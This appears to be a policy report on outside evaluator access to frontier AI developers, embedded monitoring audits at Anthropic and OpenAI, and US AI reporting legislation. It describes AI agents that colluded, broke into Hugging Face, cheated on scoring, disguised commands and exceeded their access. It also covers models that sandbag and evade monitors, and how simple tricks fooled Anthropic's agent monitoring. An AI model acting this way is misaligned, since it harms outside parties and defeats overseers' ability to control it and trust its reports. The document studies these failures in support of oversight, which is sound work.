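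Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning still cannot be sure that it has written down its real reasons. Training can make this worse. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error made the reward in 8% of one model's training episodes depend partly on the reasoning text, which could have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on tests and evade monitors built to catch this.

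Developers sometimes give evaluators a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse and has its filters turned off, as they have done for AISI. Testing this version shows how much help somebody could get if the safeguards failed. To find out how likely the safeguards are to fail, evaluators also have to attack the version that customers will use.

### Inside the model

If a developer lets evaluators fine-tune a copy of the model on data of their choice, the evaluators can train away its refusals and test what a determined person could then get from it. CAISI did not try this with GLM-5.2. It is harder to tell from the result whether the fine-tuning uncovered an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

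Some developers have also let outsiders see the probability that a model assigns to each token. If evaluators can supply a dangerous answer and see the probability of each token in it, they can multiply these to get the probability of the whole answer. They would then no longer need 30,000 attempts to find an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 times, though the result would apply only to the exact wording they supplied. Token probabilities can also reveal details of the model's size and design, which is one reason developers are reluctant to share them.

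With white-box access, evaluators can also record the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs. They can train a simple classifier to recognise patterns in those numbers, for example the pattern that occurs when the model makes a statement that contradicts information available to it. They can also change the numbers directly and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers have used such methods on open-weight models to find harmful behaviour that they had missed entirely when they only asked the models questions. The methods are therefore the best available way to test whether a model has an ability it does not show. As of January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model, although the European Commission can now demand the necessary access under Article 92.

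Even the weights of a finished model do not give a full record of its training. In one phase of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A worrying tendency can also grow during training and then become hidden when the model learns to phrase its reasoning more innocently. To see these changes, evaluators need copies of the model from several points in training. They also cannot tell from the weights whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved while working on the company's systems.

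### Inside the company

Documents and interviews help an evaluator judge whether a company's evidence supports its public claims. The evaluator can check how staff ran a test, which results they left out and what they worry about. But the records may still mislead the evaluator about how a safeguard works. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' internal activity. But its monitors did not run on the hacking tests from which agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI did not catch them. Even if the coverage figure was correct, an auditor could not have used it to learn about the activity that mattered most.

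An evaluator with access to live systems can imitate a misbehaving agent and see whether anyone notices. This is the most direct way to test the company's current monitoring, but it cannot show whether the monitoring will still work next month, because developers keep changing their models, tools and permissions.

### How much access, and for how long

Charnock and colleagues group these options into three access levels. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

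| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, full reasoning, copies from during training, safeguards off | Outline of training data and the company's own results, details of safeguards | Minor updates and models with low risk |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens | How the company ran its tests and configured the model | Significant jumps in ability |
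| AL3 | Internal workings, more flexible retraining, direct access to the filters | Full test reports, detailed make-up of the training data | Very large jumps, or when release depends on the result |

They consider AL1 the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice. They call AL2 "clearly within reach" because they think that it is unlikely to create significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. AL3 would be an experiment.

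The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, close to the 30-day maximum in the American executive order. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but can rarely design new ones or find out why a test failed. Deeper access helps little without time to use it. During a long evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators saw.

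Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which reflect how much auditors can verify without taking the company's word. An evaluator with the weights of one model might still have to take the company's word about everything else. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more private information and an assessment of the whole company. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, so no audit can do so now.

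### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 METR tried the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, in which an outsider works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR sent David Rein to attack part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him access to internal systems and made staff available for questions. He wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and only some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

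Rein found several ways for an agent to avoid or fool the monitoring. The system could misidentify the source of an agent's activity and leave it unchecked. Simple tricks fooled the AI models that reviewed agents' actions, even after he had warned the models what to look for. Anthropic fixed one gap within a day, but he suspected that 5 to 20 other basic flaws remained. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but was much less confident that it would catch any particular attack.

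The agents seemed unlikely to find these weaknesses. Rein gave them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting round Anthropic's controls and asked which were which. The best model sorted 59% correctly, which is not much better than guessing, while a human specialist got about 90% on a sample of 12. METR concluded that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own risk report. But Rein said that much of his confidence depended on the agents not knowing how the monitoring worked, and he expected that agents familiar with all the relevant code could get away with serious attacks. Anthropic's agents write a large share of its code, so their ignorance of the monitoring is a weak defence.

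An outsider testing the model through an API could not have found most of these flaws, because they were in the company's systems, and some were hard to guess without knowing those systems. Even with inside access, three weeks was too short for one person to cover everything. *Embedded Assessments*, by Charnock and colleagues, points out that the published account mentions no test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. The account also describes no procedure for a case in which Anthropic refused to fix a flaw.

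The pilot was part of a wider project on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies answered a long questionnaire and could not veto the report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. On 22 October METR published a report on a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which two evaluators spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and also found new flaws.

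### Six days at OpenAI

METR's other major case began with an accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat on the test.

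About 95% of the agents involved in the intrusion were copies of one research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. A rule that required testing only before public release would therefore not have covered that model.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six there after two further invitations. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They could also question OpenAI's researchers.

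The investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done, but they could not query the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the intrusion, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out important experiments in which the investigators would have repeated the situation with one detail changed. For instance, they could not remove the tasks that were impossible to solve honestly and see whether the agents still cheated.

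The investigators also had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems and had to request what they wanted. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check the larger collection, the investigators took 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, but that gaps in individual transcripts left them with a little over 90% of the activity.

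The remaining evidence was not entirely trustworthy. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. The investigators found only small, obvious disguises, but they might have missed better ones. OpenAI also did not copy the messages until 20 July. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from that later intrusion.

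They had no transcripts because OpenAI had limited the investigation to events up to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, though almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were good enough. A government deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would have needed answers to all of these.

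Nobody could have read the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators' agents overlooked data, reported differences that did not exist, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that their agents had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

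These limits affect the explanation more than the basic facts. The messages and transcripts leave little doubt that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, and many wrote that it went beyond their task. The report is weaker evidence about how deceptive the agents were, because that judgement depended heavily on the AI agents' summaries.

### Leaks, dependence and a shortage of people

Each increase in access gives people outside the company more that they could leak or steal. An attacker who took over an evaluator's account might copy the weights or remove safeguards. Evaluators who work with several developers could also unintentionally pass one developer's ideas to another.

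Working on site reduces the first risk, because the evaluator can use the company's computers and the data need not leave the building. Banks supervised by the European Central Bank already give inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to records. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI developers, with logs of what evaluators open, checks on the notes they take out, and a waiting period before they may join a competitor. They argue that, under strict enough terms, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who is free to move to a rival.

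Dependence on the developer is harder to remove. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that no unexplained redaction was important to its conclusions. But it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. Almost any evaluator who needs an invitation would have the same incentive.

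The proposed remedy is to agree on the terms before evaluators find anything. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep control of their reports, publish in detail at least every three months, and say when a redaction affects a conclusion. The developer could remove sensitive details but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. Serious problems would go to a named senior employee, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company did not act. Brundage and colleagues add standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and an independent body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want ways to pay auditors without relying on the company being audited.

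An AI developer might also fear that a frank assessment would later help somebody sue it. After a data breach at Capital One, an American court ordered the bank to hand over a report it had commissioned from a security consultant. Evaluators, in turn, want developers to promise not to take legal action over tests within the agreed scope.

None of this creates more evaluators. METR and Redwood had three people at OpenAI for the July investigation. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Standard contracts would save some time and accreditation might attract new firms, but for now an organisation that puts staff inside one developer has fewer people left to test another developer's models.

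Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an outside team continuing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised employee-like access. Both promises are voluntary, unlike Hungary's proposal for official EU teams, and either company could narrow its promise if the findings became uncomfortable.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

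On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

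The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been dismissed for how he did it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

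The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both may be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still disclose something he should not, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly when the disclosure is inconvenient. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had told them they could share.

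The dispute exposes a gap in the proposals for embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues ask that evaluators who report serious risks be protected from retaliation, but evaluators also depend on the employees who answer their questions. METR's investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers in July and August, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data it gave them. Agreeing on written rules before the work starts about what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who are questioned.

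## Laws and bills that would give American governments a standing view of AI development

Evaluators such as METR see inside a company only when it invites them, usually for a few weeks. A government that makes rules for AI needs information continuously. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments collect it themselves, much as they collect figures on inflation and traffic. OpenAI, where Clark then worked, had made a similar suggestion in 2019. California and New York have now passed laws that require developers to report on their most advanced models, and two bills in Congress would go further.

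### Measuring before making rules

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure how AI systems already on sale behave. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found accuracy varied considerably between demographic groups. A government could run such tests continuously and notice when an update made a system better or worse. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted officials to follow research through test scores, published papers, and the money, data and computing power that go into new models. If AI was improving faster at attacking software than at defending it, for example, a government could put more money into defence.

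Governments would employ much of the staff themselves. Universities and contractors could do specialised work, but officials would set the questions and keep the data. The public sector would also gain staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small projects for agencies that had a particular decision to make, because a new measuring body could easily produce figures that nobody used.

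They wanted governments to start measuring AI early because governments did not know enough about it to regulate it well. Without measurement, they predicted, new products would surprise officials and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and companies would fund measurement bodies that served the companies' interests. The Fable 5 order fits the first prediction fairly well, although it was a letter to one company and not a law.

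Under the proposal, officials would test only what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to company information. They would miss a model that a company used only internally, such as the OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for mandatory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers. Otherwise, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

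### Reporting, testing and blocking

Reporting requirements give officials a developer's own account of its model. To check that account, officials need the right to test the model or have someone else test it. Neither reporting requirements nor testing rights let them stop a release, even if the results are bad. They would also need the power to block models, which the European Commission has under certain conditions for models on the EU market.

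California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report before deploying a new model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires these larger companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

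California's AI safety law requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The state can pass these reports on to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write further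 rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience getting confidential information from companies.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, but the department could not block a model for doing very badly in the tests. It could only report the risks and recommend measures. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and within 360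 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Of the American laws and bills, this comes closest to Whittlestone and Clark's idea of measuring first, though it would give the government far more access than they asked for.

The main bipartisan proposal of 2026 combines reporting, testing and blocking. On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

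- **Any developer above 10²⁶ operations** would publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.
- **A large developer**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also publish a risk framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report on internal use.
- **A very large developer**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems at any time.

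The commerce secretary would have the power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
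|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Pending in the Senate | Pending in the House |
| Who must disclose | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | As in California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties at two higher levels of revenue and spending |
| What | Risk framework, model reports, incidents, internal-use risks | As in California | Code, training data, weights, technical details | As in California, plus audits and verifiers' reports |
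| To whom | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; Department of Financial Services | Energy Department | Public; Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in |
| When | Incidents in 15 days; internal use every 3 months; model report by release | Incidents in 72 hours; otherwise as in California | On request, from the start of training | Incidents in 72 hours; internal use every 3 months; verifiers' reports at least every 6 months |
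| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Right to test | No | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through private verifiers |
| Power to block | No | No | Only if the developer does not take part | Yes |

The New York penalties come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

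### Four months of internal use

Suppose all four texts are fully in force. A very large developer finishes a powerful model on 1 January, uses it internally for four months and releases it on 1 May. On 10 February, its staff discover that the model has deceived them to get around the company's monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York would hear of the deception by 13 February and California by 25 February. If the developer files its summaries of internal-use risks at the end of each quarter, both states would also receive one by 31 March. It would summarize the developer's own assessment, which neither state could check by testing the model. The public would get a transparency report by 1 May.

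Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could ask for the weights in January, or during training, and test the model for most of the four months. But it would need to know that the new model existed. The bill also does not separately require developers to report incidents, so the department might not learn of the deception unless it asked or saw the same behaviour in its own tests. A developer that refused a request on 1 January would owe at least $120 million by 1 May and could not release the model, though the bill would not stop it from using the model internally.

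Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would get the incident report by 13 February and a summary of internal-use risks by 31 March. The verifier could examine the model from January, but its next regular report might not be due until after the release, for instance on 30 June if the last one came at the end of December. However, it would have seven days to report that a new model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. The secretary could then suspend the internal use, which officials could not do under the other three texts.

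By comparison, Executive Order 14409 has a 30-day limit, so the government could see the model on 1 April at the earliest, and only if the developer volunteered. The difference matters because open-weight models catch up within months.

The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Developers would have a year after Commerce licensed the first suitable verifier to hire one. If everyone used the full time, verifiers would start work about 18 months after the law passed.

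### Costs, secrets and the danger of abuse

The size thresholds answer much of the complaint about cost, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford a verifier. AISI's budget suggests that the testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be expensive for the government too, but Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding. The same review predicts that compulsory disclosure with large fines would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". That seems too confident, because the programme would expire after seven years and the Energy Department could not set up a permanent system without another law.

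Developers also worry about their trade secrets. SB 53 exempts reports from California's public-records law, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from public-records law at the federal level. Developers could redact what they publish under the bill, but they would have to justify the redactions, and federal officials could see the verifiers' reports in full. A company could also require its auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies.

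The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is weaker on security because it would let the Energy Department collect the weights of every leading American model without stating how the department must protect them. The department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, but a single break-in could release several companies' models at once. Testing the models on the developers' computers would be safer, and the bill does not rule this out.

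Political abuse is a more serious objection to the FRONTIER Act, because one member of the cabinet could shut down a company's main product. As safeguards, an order would have to state its basis and what would end it, Congress would receive a copy, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the decision. Anthropic, which asked for a statutory process when it withdrew Fable 5, would have had all of these protections. But the secretary could issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", and that order could last 45 days, while the whole Fable 5 episode lasted 18. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but would appoint that official and could ignore the advice.

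The bill would also make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another letter like the one to Anthropic, because Commerce could argue again that it was controlling exports.

Rules based on computing power can become outdated quickly. If better algorithms keep halving the operations needed every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cited for image recognition, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.6 × 10²⁵, which would fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require Congress to approve any change. Both bills would still cover the largest developers, which usually reach new abilities first, but they could miss a later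 company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

It is also unclear how verifiers would reach their judgments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a similar plan by OpenAI because its evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which nobody can reliably calculate. The bill would let Commerce revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, but this helps only if somebody has developed better ones. Whittlestone and Clark's plan to build public expertise first looks stronger on this point, though four months of internal use is a long time without any rules.

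### State laws and the new Congress

Overriding state law has been among the most contentious parts of the federal proposals. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft from June that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

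The July bill has a narrower override. It would bar states from setting their own requirements for developers to be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The override is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers. One national set of rules would save companies some duplicated work. But Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, so if the override took effect at once, officials could receive fewer reports than they do now for several months.

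A separate Senate draft would have gone further. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They disagreed about who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

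Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote on their bill in September, but Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act on AI before the election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

Democrats then won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on. Representative Ted Lieu has already proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to the Democratic leadership. Since House Democrats opposed the June freeze on state laws, a new version of the FRONTIER Act may well give states more freedom to pass their own. That could reduce its Republican support, which it will probably still need because most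 bills require 60 votes in the Senate. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

The new majority can demand information without him. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026), which congressional committees can use to obtain company documents and question executives under oath. A committee could ask in January which models companies are using internally, but it would have to ask again about later models.
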